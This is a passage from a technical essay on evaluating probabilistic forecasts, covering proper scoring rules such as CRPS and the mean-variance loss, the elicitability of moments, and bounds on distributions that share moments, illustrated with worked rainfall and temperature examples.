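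The editor could run a simple version without a posterior. Suppose Ben had stated his normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 5 every day. A simulated year would contain about 58 negative readings, and the chance of a year with none is below one in 10²⁷. If Ada had stated her exponential distribution every day, her simulated years would contain no completely dry days, while the real year has many. Both forecasts fail, and the editor learns how to improve each one but not which one to print.

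The objection to averaging squared errors does not apply to these checks. If the truth is N(0, 1), data simulated from the forecast "exactly 0" have a standard deviation of 0, while real data have one near 1. A check on the standard deviation rejects that forecast, even though its average squared error is lower than that of the true distribution.

### What held-out data add

Posterior predictive checks have a separate weakness because they use the same data to fit the model and to test it. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, show how this can hide a gross error. They fit a normal distribution with known variance and unknown mean, and use the sample mean as the test statistic. The fitted mean follows the sample mean so closely that about half the simulated means fall above it. The p-value, the proportion of simulated means above the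 observed one, therefore tends to 0.5 whether the data are normal or come from the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution.

One remedy is to fit the model on one part of the data and compute the statistic on the rest. As the sample grows, the means of the two parts get closer if the data are normal, but not if they are Cauchy, because the mean of any number of Cauchy draws is as spread out as a single draw. For Cauchy data, the held-out check therefore rejects the normal model with probability approaching 1. In a regression with 50 observations and 100 coefficients, the held-out check also rejected overfitted models that the ordinary check accepted.

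Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, developed the same method independently and calculated how often it detects an error. In one example the model is normal with an assumed standard deviation, and the statistic is again the mean. At the 5% significance level, their formula gives these rejection rates for very large samples:

| Assumed standard deviation | Rejection rate |
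|---|---|
| Half the true value | 33% |
| The true value | 5% |
| Twice the true value | under 0.01% |

Ranking models by this check would favour the one that was too wide, whereas the average squared error favours forecasts that are too narrow. Li and Huggins propose combining the p-values from several splits of the data, and prove that the combined check's probability of detecting errors approaches 1 as the data grow.

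Checking and ranking overlap. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (2026) notes that if four models out of five fail their checks and the fifth passes, that is already a comparison. But two forecasts can both pass, or both fail like Ada's and Ben's, and the editor still needs a proper loss to rank them.

### Subtracting half the distance between two draws

A simple correction removes the unwanted variance. Let X and X′ be two independent draws from the forecast. Their average squared distance is 2σ², so half of it is the variance, and

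E[(X − y)²] − ½ E[(X − X′)²] = (y − μ)².

This is the squared error of the mean, the proper loss under which Ada and Ben always tie.

Absolute distance gives a much better result. The corrected loss is

E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

and it equals CRPS, as Waghmare and Ziegel note. To see why, observe that the distance between two numbers is the total length of the thresholds t that lie between them:

|x − y| = ∫ (1{x ≤ t} − 1{y ≤ t})² dt.

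Expanding the square and averaging over X gives

E|X − y| = ∫ [F(t) + 1{y ≤ t} − 2F(t)1{y ≤ t}] dt.

The same calculation with X′ in place of y gives ½ E|X − X′| = ∫ [F(t) − F(t)²] dt. Subtracting this from E|X − y| leaves ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt, which is CRPS. On Tuesday, Ada's loss is 7.91 − 2.50 = 5.41 and Ben's is 7.37 − 2.82 = 4.55, as before.

The next table shows the expected losses of four forecasts when the truth is N(0, 1).

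| Forecast | Average squared error | Corrected | Average absolute error | Corrected (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 (the truth) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.128 | 0.564 |
| Exactly 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.892 | 0.610 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.784 | 0.656 |

Both uncorrected columns favour "exactly 0". The corrected squared error can't separate the four forecasts, and only CRPS puts the truth first.

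If the editor subtracts c times the average absolute distance instead of half of it, the normal forecast with mean 0 that has the lowest expected loss has variance 2c²/(1 − 2c²). This equals the true value of 1 only when c = ½. The standard deviation that minimizes the expected loss is 0.69 when c = 0.4 and 1.60 when c = 0.6.

This matters for weather forecasts, which often come as an ensemble, a set of M simulated futures. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) gives two versions of the corrected loss for ensembles. The standard version averages over all M² pairs of members, including each member paired with itself at distance zero, which shrinks the average distance between members by a factor of (M − 1)/M. For M = 10 members drawn from a stated normal distribution, this has the same effect as using c = 0.45, and the best standard deviation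 to state is 0.83 instead of 1.

The "fair" version divides by M(M − 1), which removes this bias. But if all members except one equal the observation, the last can take any value x without changing the loss, because its error adds |x − y|/M and the spread term subtracts the same amount. A weighted average of the two versions avoids this problem.

*Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles* (2026) uses the fair version and reports its two parts separately, as the members' average error and their average distance from each other. If the forecast distribution is correct, the two have the same expected value, so a ratio far from 1 indicates that the ensemble is too narrow or too wide.

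### Turning an improper loss into a proper one

*Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) gives a general method for correcting an improper loss L. For each forecast P, it finds the report P\* that has the lowest expected loss for someone who believes P, and defines a new loss L\*(P, y) = L(P\*, y). The forecaster states P, and the evaluator replaces it with the report that would best exploit L.

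The proof that L\* is proper takes one line. For any truth Q,

L\*(P, Q) = L(P\*, Q) ≥ L(Q\*, Q) = L\*(Q, Q),

because Q\* is by definition the best report when the truth is Q. The method is a special case of a construction that Dawid and Musio describe in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014), which turns almost any decision problem into a proper loss, as with the trader's awning.

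For the average squared error, P\* puts all the probability on the mean, so the repaired loss is again the squared error of the mean. For the average absolute error, P\* puts all the probability on the median, so the repaired loss is |y − median|. This loss is proper but depends only on the median, whereas subtracting half the distance between draws gave the strictly proper CRPS. Brehmer and Gneiting's method makes honest forecasting optimal, but it gives the same loss to all forecasts that share the same P\*.

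When different forecasts have different P\*, the repaired loss can be strictly proper. Brehmer and Gneiting replace the square in CRPS with another power α. A forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance then minimizes the expected loss by reporting 33% if α = 3 and 6% if α = 1.5. For any α above 1, different beliefs lead to different reports, so the repaired loss is strictly proper on a suitable class of distributions.

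The method also helps when an editor cares mainly about heavy rain. A log loss counted only on days with more than 10 millimetres is improper, because a forecaster does best by moving all the probability above 10. The repaired loss applies this shift to every forecast by dividing its density by its probability of exceeding 10. For Tuesday's reading of 12, the repaired loss is 2.01 for Ada and 1.67 for Ben.

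Another example is the loss (σ² − (y − μ)²)², which compares the stated variance with the squared error of the stated mean. If Ada believed her exponential distribution with mean 5 and variance 25, she would minimize her expected loss by stating mean 10 and variance 50. The repaired loss adds a term involving the third moment about the mean, which measures the asymmetry that creates this incentive.

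The method fails when no best report exists. Under the linear loss −p(y), a forecaster with a smooth density can always lower the expected loss by reporting a taller, narrower spike. The squared error divided by the stated variance, (y − μ)²/σ², also has no best report, because stating a larger variance always lowers its expected value. If the evaluator caps the variance, the best report always states the maximum variance, and the repaired loss is again equivalent to the squared error of the mean.

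## Comparing forecasts by their means, variances and higher moments

The squared error of the mean can't separate Ada from Ben, so the editor could also score the stated variance, then the third moment, and so on. Each of these extensions can be made proper, but however many moments the editor adds, some different forecasts will still tie.

### The mean-variance loss

For a forecast with mean μ and variance v, the mean-variance loss is

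log v + (y − μ)²/v.

Many statisticians call it the Dawid-Sebastiani score, after Dawid and Sebastiani (1999). *Coherent dispersion criteria for optimal experimental design* characterised criteria that depend only on the dispersion matrix, which extends the variance to several quantities. The second term alone is the improper loss that rewards ever larger variances, and adding log v removes that incentive.

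The true mean and variance minimise the expected loss whatever the shape of the true distribution. Suppose the outcome has mean m and variance s². The expected loss is

log v + [s² + (m − μ)²]/v,

and for every v the best choice of μ is m. Setting μ = m and writing r = s²/v turns the expected loss into log s² + r − log r. Since log r ≤ r − 1, with equality only at r = 1, the expected loss is at least 1 + log s², and it reaches that value only when v = s². The proof uses the same inequality as the one for the log loss, and it needs only a finite, positive variance. Gressmann and colleagues prove the result with calculus and stress that it doesn't assume a normal distribution.

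The loss gap for a forecast with the right mean is r − 1 − log r, where r is the true variance divided by the forecast variance. The gap is 1.61 if the forecast standard deviation is half the true one and 0.64 if it is double. CRPS ranks these two errors in the opposite order. When the truth is N(0, 1) and the forecast is normal, its gap is 0.05 for half the standard deviation and 0.09 for double.

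A simulation in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) shows what the variance term adds. The mean of the outcome and the logarithm of its variance both change linearly with a feature x. Lindgren fitted three models to 20 observations, then scored them and the true model on 2,000 new observations, many with x outside the fitted range.

| Model | Average squared error | Average mean-variance loss |
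|---|---|---|
| Constant mean, constant variance | 8.29 | 6.35 |
| Linear mean, constant variance | 7.39 | 4.82 |
| Linear mean, changing variance | 6.99 | 1.51 |
| True model | 6.68 | 1.08 |

The squared error barely separates the second and third models, which differ mainly in how they treat the variance, but the mean-variance loss separates them clearly.

For a normal forecast, the log loss is half the mean-variance loss plus ½ log(2π). So if every forecaster must state a normal distribution, the two losses rank them the same way, even when the truth is not normal. If forecasters may state other distributions, the mean-variance loss scores each forecast as if it were the normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

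That is why Ada and Ben tie again. On Tuesday both lose log 25 + 49/25 = 5.18, and they would tie for any other reading. The two-peaked temperature distribution and its normal rival also tie. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so each has a loss of y² every day and an expected loss of 1. The rival's log-loss gap of 0.038 is the entropy of the normal distribution, which is the highest possible for a given variance, minus the entropy of the true two-peaked distribution.

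### Why the variance has no loss of its own

Squared error scores a forecast's mean on its own, but no loss does the same for the variance. The editor therefore can't use separate scores to tell a forecaster which of the two needs work.

Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if some loss comparing a reported number x with the outcome y has its lowest expected value only when x is the quantity's true value. Every moment, including the mean, is elicitable, as *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) notes, because the squared error (x − yᵏ)² works for the kth moment.

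Now suppose some loss did the same for the variance, and apply it to the weather front. If the front passes early, the temperature departure is normal with mean −0.8 and variance 0.36, so the best report is 0.36. If it passes late, the mean is 0.8 but the variance is the same, so the best report is again 0.36. When the two cases are equally likely, the expected loss of any report is the average of its expected losses in the two cases, so 0.36 is still the best report. But the variance of the mixture is 1, which contradicts the assumption.

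Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, gives the general calculation. If two distributions have variance t and means m₁ and m₂, a mixture with weights λ and 1 − λ has variance

t + λ(1 − λ)(m₁ − m₂)².

If two distributions share the value of an elicitable quantity, their mixtures must share it too. Brehmer traces this condition to Kent Osband's doctoral thesis. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) uses it to show that the sum of two different quantiles is generally not elicitable. The condition is necessary but not always sufficient. Brehmer's example is the mode, the most likely value, which satisfies the condition but has no suitable loss.

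Whether the variance has a suitable loss also depends on the class of distributions. If every distribution in the class has mean zero, the variance equals the second moment, and (v − y²)² is a suitable loss for it. The contradiction disappears because the two components, with means −0.8 and 0.8, no longer belong to the class.

The pair (mean, variance) is elicitable without any such knowledge. Stating μ and v is equivalent to stating the first two moments, μ and v + μ², and each of those has its own squared error. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) adds the two errors to get

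(μ − y)² + (v + μ² − y²)².

The mean-variance loss is another solution, and it also follows from the tangent construction for proper losses. Write a and b for the first two moments. The function 1 + log(b − a²) is concave in (a, b), and it is the entropy of the mean-variance loss. Its tangent plane at the forecast's moments, evaluated at a = y and b = y², has height

1 + log v − 2μ(y − μ)/v + (y² − v − μ²)/v,

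which simplifies to log v + (y − μ)²/v.

Because the mean-variance loss scores the mean and variance jointly, a forecaster whose mean is wrong by d minimises the expected loss by stating a variance of s² + d², where s² is the true variance. For example, if the true variance is 1 and the stated mean is off by 1, stating a variance of 1 gives an expected loss of 2, while stating a variance of 2 gives 1.69. The larger variance is a reasonable response to a biased mean, but the editor can't read it as an estimate of s² alone.

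Brehmer notes that skewness and kurtosis, which describe asymmetry and heavy tails, behave like the variance. Neither is elicitable alone, but each is when the forecaster also states the moments used to compute it. Expected shortfall, which banks use to measure the average loss on the worst days, is not elicitable alone either. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015) proves that it can be scored together with value at risk, the quantile that marks where the worst days begin.

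### Scoring k moments

Let mⱼ be the jth moment of the forecast. With positive weights wⱼ, the k-moment loss is

w₁(m₁ − y)² + w₂(m₂ − y²)² + … + wₖ(mₖ − yᵏ)².

The expected value of each term is the variance of Yʲ plus the squared difference between the forecast's jth moment and the true one. The loss gap is therefore the weighted sum of these squared differences. The gap is never negative, so the loss is proper, but it is zero for every forecast with the right first k moments, so the loss is strictly proper only if those moments determine the distribution.

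The expected loss is finite only if the outcome has 2k finite moments, because the last term contains y²ᵏ. The editor can relax this requirement by expanding the squares and dropping every y²ʲ, which is the same for all forecasters. Each term then becomes wⱼ(mⱼ² − 2mⱼyʲ), so the expected loss needs only k finite moments. Brehmer makes the corresponding point for the mean, which needs only a finite first moment once the loss has a suitable form. The usual standard error for the difference between two forecasters' average losses still needs 2k finite moments, because that difference contains yᵏ and its variance depends on the mean of y²ᵏ.

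Ada's and Ben's third moments are 750 and 500, so a three-moment loss can finally separate them. Suppose Ada's exponential distribution is the truth every day. The first two terms cancel, and with w₃ = 1 Ben's loss minus Ada's is

500y³ − 312,500.

The expected difference in loss is 62,500, so Ada's forecast does better on average. But it has the lower loss only when the reading exceeds 8.5 millimetres, which happens on 18% of days. The wrong forecast has the lower loss on the other 82%. The result depends mainly on very wet days, which make the comparison extremely noisy. The standard deviation of the daily difference is 26 times its mean, so the expected difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 2,700 days. Under the log loss, this takes about 23 days.

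Changing the weights doesn't help here, because the two forecasts differ in only one term. When several moments differ, the weights matter a lot, because the terms have different units (millimetres to the second, fourth and sixth powers) and the term with the highest power can easily dominate the others.

### Moments as checks on a single forecaster

Moments can also be used to check whether a single forecaster's distributions match the outcomes. Tsyplakov's *Evaluation of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2013) sets out the general method. The evaluator chooses a function of the outcome, such as y or y², and computes its expected value under each day's forecast. If the forecasts are right, the differences between the actual and expected values average to zero, up to chance. The evaluator divides the average difference by its standard error to judge whether it is too large to be due to chance.

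Passing a few such checks proves little, as one of Tsyplakov's simulated examples shows. The outcome each day is normal with variance 1 and a mean M that depends on the previous two days. An "unfocused" forecaster knows M but states an equal mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1. One is centred at M and the other at M + 1 or M − 1, depending on a coin toss.

The average error of this forecaster's mean is zero, and the average squared error is 1.25, which equals the variance of the stated mixture. So the forecasts pass checks on both the mean and the variance. They also pass the usual check in econometrics, which evaluates each forecast's cumulative distribution function at the outcome and looks for an even spread of values between 0 and 1.

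Checking whether the forecast errors are correlated with the forecasts does expose the problem, because the outcome tends to fall below the forecast mean when the coin toss raises it. Tsyplakov's version of this check rejected the unfocused forecaster in 99.8% of simulations with 150 days each, but it rejected a combination of two simpler forecasts, which is also miscalibrated, in only 17%.

Proper losses rank the unfocused forecaster correctly, with no need to guess which check would reveal its flaw. Tsyplakov's expected log losses, with the sign changed so that lower is better, are 1.418 for the ideal forecaster, 1.456 for a forecaster who ignores recent days, and 1.529 for the unfocused one. The mean-variance loss is enough to separate the ideal and unfocused forecasters here, with expected values of 1 and log 1.25 + 1 = 1.22 respectively.

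Tsyplakov also states that each of a forecaster's distributions matches the distribution of outcomes on the days when the forecaster states it if and only if the forecasts give the right average for every function of the outcome and the forecast. Checking a finite list of functions therefore tests only necessary conditions for this match.

### Why no finite list of moments is enough

Gressmann and colleagues are right that infinitely many moments are needed, but their reason, that "the set of possible distributions has infinite cardinality", does not establish this. There are infinitely many exponential distributions, and the mean alone is enough to distinguish them.

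A single real number can encode any distribution on the real line. A cumulative distribution function is determined by its values at the rational numbers. Listing those values and interleaving their decimal digits produces one real number that determines the whole function. A counting argument therefore can't show that more than one number is needed.

Different distributions can have the same k moments because moments are averages, which are linear in the probabilities. A distribution on any k + 2 possible outcomes has k + 2 probabilities. Requiring them to sum to 1 and to have k given moments imposes k + 1 linear equations. With more unknowns than equations, we can always change the probabilities while still satisfying all of the equations. If the starting probabilities are all positive, a small enough change keeps them positive and gives a different distribution with the same k moments.

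For k = 2, suppose a forecast assigns probabilities to 0, 1, 2 and 3 storms in a week. Adding a multiple of (1, −3, 3, −1) to those probabilities leaves their total, the mean and the second moment unchanged.

| Storms | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Mean | Second moment | Third moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 9 |
| Second forecast | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |

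The first forecast gives a 25% chance of exactly one storm in the week, and the second rules that out. But any loss that uses only the first two moments gives both forecasts the same score, however many storms occur.

The argument applies to any k averages, not just averages of powers of y. Replacing some moments with the average absolute value or the average of cos(Y) would only change which forecasts tie. The argument also extends to densities if narrow bumps replace the single outcomes. The set of all distributions has infinitely many independent directions, and k averages can fix only k of them.

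### A smooth example for any k

The Legendre polynomials give a continuous example with simple formulas. Let Legₙ be the Legendre polynomial of degree n. On the interval from −1 to 1, its values stay between −1 and 1, the integral of its product with any polynomial of lower degree is zero, and the integral of its square is 2/(2n + 1).

Suppose the true density is uniform, equal to ½ on [−1, 1], and a rival states the density

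½(1 + Legₖ₊₁(x)).

This function is never negative because the polynomial never falls below −1. Its total area is 1, and its first k moments match those of the uniform distribution, because the extra term integrates to zero against 1, x, …, xᵏ.

For k = 4 the polynomial is Leg₅(x) = (63x⁵ − 70x³ + 15x)/8. The rival's density is 0 at the left end, then oscillates between 0.29 and 0.71 before rising to 1 at the right end. The first four moments of both distributions are 0, 1/3, 0 and 1/5.

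The integrated squared gap is ¼ × 2/11 = 1/22. For CRPS, the difference between the two cumulative distribution functions is (Leg₆ − Leg₄)/22, and integrating its square gives 1/1287, or about 0.0008. The last column below shows how many independent days it takes for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error.

| Loss | Uniform (truth) | Rival | Gap | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-moment loss, all weights 1 | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0 | never |
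| Integrated squared loss | −0.500 | −0.455 | 0.045 | 176 |
| CRPS | 0.3333 | 0.3341 | 0.0008 | 294 |

The CRPS gap is only about 0.2% of the expected CRPS of 1/3. But the daily differences between the two forecasters' CRPS values are also small, so the editor needs less than twice as many days to tell the forecasters apart as with the integrated squared loss.

Adding a fifth moment would distinguish the two forecasts, since the rival's fifth moment is 8/693, about 0.0115, and the true one is 0. But a loss on the fifth moment alone would take about 10,900 days, or 30 years, to do so. Scoring the average of Leg₅(Y), a combination of the first, third and fifth moments, would take 176 days, the same as the integrated squared loss. The moments therefore contain the information needed, but scoring raw powers of y uses it inefficiently. The editor would also need to know in advance which combination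 to use, and another rival could match its true average.

The same construction works for every k. The integrated squared gap is 1/(4k + 6) and the CRPS gap is 1/[(2k + 1)(2k + 3)(2k + 5)], so both shrink as k grows but never reach zero. At the right end of the interval, however, the rival density is 1 and the true density is ½ for every k. Separate bounds describe how far apart two distributions with k matching moments can be.

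### When finitely many moments are enough

The dimension argument applies only if the class of distributions has more independent directions than the list has moments. If the editor knows in advance that the true distribution and all the forecasts belong to a small enough class, a finite list of moments can identify them.

One such case is a known list of n possible outcomes, for which n − 1 moments are enough. For each outcome there is a polynomial of degree n − 1 that equals 1 there and 0 at all the others, and its average is the probability of that outcome. With 0, 1, 2 or 3 storms, for example, the probability of 3 is

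E[Y(Y − 1)(Y − 2)]/6 = (m₃ − 3m₂ + 2m₁)/6,

which gives 1/4 for the first forecast in the storm table and 1/6 for the second. For rain and no rain, n = 2 and the mean is enough. The result is of little practical use for long lists. A gauge that reads in tenths of a millimetre up to 100 has 1,001 possible readings, and nobody can estimate the thousandth moment from a year of data.

A few moments can also be enough when the distributions belong to a known parametric family. The mean identifies an exponential distribution, and the mean and variance identify a normal one, so the mean-variance loss is strictly proper when every distribution considered is normal. The relevant moments must also exist. Xu and He (2023), in *Robust Probabilistic Prediction for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, give the example of Student's t distributions, a bell-shaped family in which the heaviest-tailed members have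 no variance and some have no mean. They also warn that a forecasting method performs much worse if it assumes normal noise when the noise is heavy-tailed.

The remaining case is mixtures with a known number of simple components. If two distributions each put all their probability on at most r values, which may differ between them, they use at most 2r values together. By the result for finite lists, they are then identical if their first 2r − 1 moments agree. The same number of moments identifies a mixture of r normal distributions with a known common variance, because subtracting the contribution of the normal noise from each moment in turn leaves the moments of a distribution on at most r values.

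The temperature example has two components with variance 0.36, so its first three moments, 0, 1 and 0, are enough to determine the component means and their weights. Removing the noise leaves 0, 0.64 and 0 as the moments of the component means, and the only distribution on two values with those moments puts equal weight on −0.8 and 0.8. If the component variances are also unknown, more moments are needed. In 1894 Karl Pearson fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to measurements of crabs by matching five moments, and used the sixth to choose between the solutions.

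The first three moments identify the two-peaked distribution only if the editor knows its class beforehand and has ruled out the single normal distribution. That normal distribution has the same first three moments as the truth: 0, 1 and 0. The two first differ in the fourth moment, which is 3 for the normal distribution and 2.18 for the truth.

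## How much a finite set of matching moments proves

The two-peaked temperature distribution and its normal rival share three moments, and their cumulative distribution functions never differ by more than 0.046. Matching finitely many moments limits how far apart two distributions can be. Chebyshev, Markov and Stieltjes began studying such limits in the nineteenth century. Lindsay and Basak (2000), in *Moments Determine the Tail of a Distribution (But Not Much Else)*, revived one of the old bounds and gave a simple formula for it.

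### The Lindsay-Basak bound

Let F and G be two cumulative distribution functions with the same first 2p moments, m₁ to m₂ₚ. Then, at every x,

|F(x) − G(x)| ≤ 1/(v′M⁻¹v).

Here v is the column vector (1, x, x², …, xᵖ) and v′ is its transpose. M is the (p + 1) × (p + 1) matrix whose entry in row i and column j, counting from 0, is the moment of order i + j, so its first row is 1, m₁, …, mₚ. The polynomial v′M⁻¹v has degree 2p in x and is the same for F and G because it uses only moments they share.

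Ada's and Ben's forecasts share their first two moments, so p = 1 and the rows of M are (1, 5) and (5, 50). The formula gives

v′M⁻¹v = 1 + (x − 5)²/25.

At 10 millimetres the bound is 0.5 and the two forecasts differ by 0.023. At 20 millimetres the bound is 0.1 and they differ by 0.017. The bound is much larger than the differences because it covers every pair of distributions with mean 5 and variance 25.

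### Where the bound comes from

F(x) is the average, under F, of a step function that equals 1 up to x and 0 beyond it. Suppose P and Q are polynomials of degree at most 2p, with P never below the step function and Q never above it. The average of each polynomial depends only on the first 2p moments, which F and G share, so it is the same under both distributions. Both F(x) and G(x) lie between the average of Q and the average of P, so they differ by at most the average of P − Q.

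We still need to make P − Q small on average. *One more proof of the Erdős–Turán inequality* (Feldheim and Sodin, 2009) gives a short version of the classical construction. P and Q both touch the step at p points other than x, and at x P is 1 and Q is 0. P − Q then has a double zero at each of the p points, so it must be the square of a polynomial R of degree p with R(x) = 1.

Write c for the column of R's coefficients. The average of R² is c′Mc, and the condition R(x) = 1 becomes c′v = 1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

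1 = (c′v)² ≤ (c′Mc)(v′M⁻¹v),

so the average of R² is at least 1/(v′M⁻¹v). The classical construction chooses the touching points so that the two sides are equal, which gives the bound.

Since R² is 1 at x and never negative, its average is at least the probability of the value x. The bound is therefore also the largest probability that any distribution with these moments can place on exactly x. Gilboa and Peled (2014), in *A differential version of the Chebyshev-Markov-Stieltjes inequalities*, note that a single distribution attains both the highest possible probability of a value at most x and the lowest possible probability of a value below x.

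### The centre and the tails of a normal distribution

For the standard normal distribution and four moments, M has rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 3), and the bound simplifies to 2/(3 + x⁴). The table also gives the bound for longer lists of moments.

| x | Bound, 4 moments | Bound, 8 moments | Bound, 20 moments | Normal probability above x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
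| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.089 | 0.052 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.0075 | 0.0046 | 0.0013 |
| 4 | 0.0077 | 0.0006 | 0.00015 | 0.00003 |

The bound is small far from the centre, where the term x²ᵖ makes the polynomial large. A rival distribution with much more probability there would have too high a 2pth moment. Near zero, even a large change in the distribution hardly affects the high moments. The bound at zero is close to √(π/K) when the number of moments K is large, and it is still 0.22 with 60 moments.

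Matching moments constrains the tails tightly only in absolute terms. At x = 4 the bound for eight moments is 0.0006, which is 19 times the normal probability of exceeding 4. A distribution can match all eight moments and put probability 0.0006 on the value 4. An insurer can't tell from eight moments whether an extreme loss has a chance of 1 in 32,000 or 1 in 1,700.

Computer scientists have reached similar rates in work on testable learning, where an algorithm checks its assumptions about the data before relying on them. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) finds that matching about 1/ε² moments of a normal distribution, up to logarithmic factors, fixes the probabilities of intervals to within ε. An earlier argument needed about 1/ε⁴. For tails, *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) uses a weaker guarantee that needs only about log(1/ε)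 matching moments. If a one-sided event is not too rare under the normal distribution, it is also not too rare under the distribution that matches those moments.

### The worst case against the normal distribution

Lindsay and Basak implied that some distribution attains their bound against the normal. Portnoy's *Maximizing Probability Bounds Under Moment-Matching Restrictions* (2015) partly corrected this, and a longer note, *Exact Probability Bounds under Moment-matching Restrictions* (2018), contains the proofs. Both papers concern the gap at zero.

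With four moments matched, the worst-case distribution puts probability 2/3 on zero and 1/6 on each of ±√3. Its variance is (1/3) × 3 = 1 and its fourth moment is (1/3) × 9 = 3, as for the normal. Its cumulative distribution function at zero is 5/6, compared with 1/2 for the normal, so the gap is 1/3, half the bound of 2/3. The full 2/3 is the gap between two extreme distributions with these same four moments, one with 5/6 of its probability at or below zero and the other with barely more than 1/6.

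Portnoy shows that the gap is half the bound whenever an even number of even moments match. The matching distribution furthest from the normal then puts all its probability on the zeros of a Hermite polynomial, one of a family of polynomials that are orthogonal under the normal distribution. With 60 moments matched, it has 31 possible values, including zero, which has probability 22%. It gives no probability to values between 0 and 0.56, where the normal puts 21%.

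If the number of even moments is odd, no distribution attains the largest gap, but some come arbitrarily close to it. With six moments, for example, we can move the outer values of the three-value rival slightly inwards, put a total probability of 0.0000064 on ±10 and adjust the weights slightly. All six moments then match the normal's, and the gap at zero is 0.330. Moving the two distant values further out brings the gap closer to 1/3. The sixth moment constrains the centre so little because a probability of a few in a million, placed far out, is enough to correct it.

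These rivals consist of isolated values but are easy to smooth. Multiplying a draw from the three-value distribution by √0.91 and adding independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.3 gives a draw from a smooth distribution. The same operation turns a standard normal draw into another standard normal draw, so the smoothed distribution still has the normal's first five moments. Its density has three peaks and is 0.02 at ±0.9, where the normal density is 0.27. The smoothed distribution gives a 55% chance of an outcome within 0.4 of zero, compared with 31% under the normal.

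### Other distributions and a slower general bound

Matching moments proves more when the outcomes are bounded. For the uniform distribution on [−1, 1], the bound at zero is 0.44 with four moments and 0.05 with 60. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 at the centre takes about 150 moments for the uniform distribution and about 7,900 for the normal. Smooth distributions with the same moments are often much closer than the worst case. The one built from a Legendre polynomial, which matches four moments of the uniform distribution, differs from it by 0.03 at zero, while the worst distribution matching four moments differs by 0.22.

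Pfeffer and Zabolotnyi (2026), in *Analytic properties of distributions associated with multi-state Random Number Generators*, apply the same bounds to a random number between 0 and 1 whose digits come from throws of a die. If the die is unfair, the random number has no density. They prove that, for any continuous cumulative distribution function on [0, 1], upper and lower step functions built from the moments converge uniformly to it. For dice, they calculate how many moments guarantee a given error ε. With binary digits from a fair coin, the required number of moments grows like 1/ε, but if the coin lands heads 90% of the time, it grows like (1/ε)^6.6.

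A more general bound, due to Klebanov and Mkrtchyan (1980), limits the distance over the whole line at once. Lin (2017), in *Recent Developments on the Moment Problem*, states it for two distributions with the same first 2n moments. Let C be the sum of m₂ₖ^(−1/(2k)) for k from 1 to n − 1. Then

Lévy distance ≤ c × log(1 + C)/C^(1/4),

where c depends only on the second moment. The Lévy distance is the smallest ε for which F(x − ε) − ε ≤ G(x) ≤ F(x + ε) + ε at every x, so it tolerates small errors in location as well as in probability.

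This bound shrinks very slowly. For the normal distribution, C grows like 2.3√n, so halving C^(−1/4) takes 256 times as many moments. Because of the logarithm, the bound rises at first, from 0.69c with four moments to about 1.5c at around 1,000, and doesn't fall below 0.69c again until about 1.6 billion. The bound is useful mainly in theory. It tends to zero whenever C grows without limit, which is Carleman's condition for the full sequence of moments to identify the distribution.

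Because large moments add little to C when the tails are heavier, the bound shrinks even more slowly. Klivans and Meka (2013), in *Moment-Matching Polynomials*, use a related bound with the same power of −1/4. They find that with k moments, the sum of moment terms grows at least like √k when the tails fall as fast as a normal distribution's, but they guarantee only log k growth when the tails fall exponentially, as Ada's do. With logarithmic growth, halving C^(−1/4) means raising the number of moments to the 16th power.

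### Estimating moments from outcomes

All these bounds assume the moments match exactly. The editor can calculate a forecast's moments from the stated distribution, but has to estimate the moments of the outcomes. If Ben's normal forecasts are right, (y − μ)/σ is a draw from the standard normal distribution every day, even when μ and σ change, so the editor can pool a year of these values. The kth sample moment is the average of their kth powers.

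Its variance over N independent observations is the variance of Yᵏ divided by N. Dividing the standard error by the true moment gives the relative error,

√[(m₂ₖ/mₖ² − 1)/N].

Estimating the kth moment, mₖ, with a relative error of 10% requires N = 100 × (m₂ₖ/mₖ² − 1) observations. The fourth and eighth moments of the standard normal distribution are 3 and 105, so estimating its fourth moment requires 100 × (105/9 − 1), or about 1,070 observations.

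| Moment | Observations needed, normal | Observations needed, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 200 | 500 |
| 4th | 1,070 | 6,900 |
| 8th | 18,300 | 1.3 million |
| 12th | 293,000 | 270 million |

For the normal distribution, the number of observations needed grows about fourfold each time the order of the moment rises by two. Estimating the 60th moment this accurately would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ observations. Even a distribution whose first 60 moments match the normal's exactly can differ from it by 0.11 in cumulative probability at the centre.

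Checking low moments takes a manageable amount of data. An editor who knows to check the fourth moment needs about 140 days to separate the two-peaked temperature distribution from the competing normal distribution by two standard errors, compared with 180 days using the log loss.

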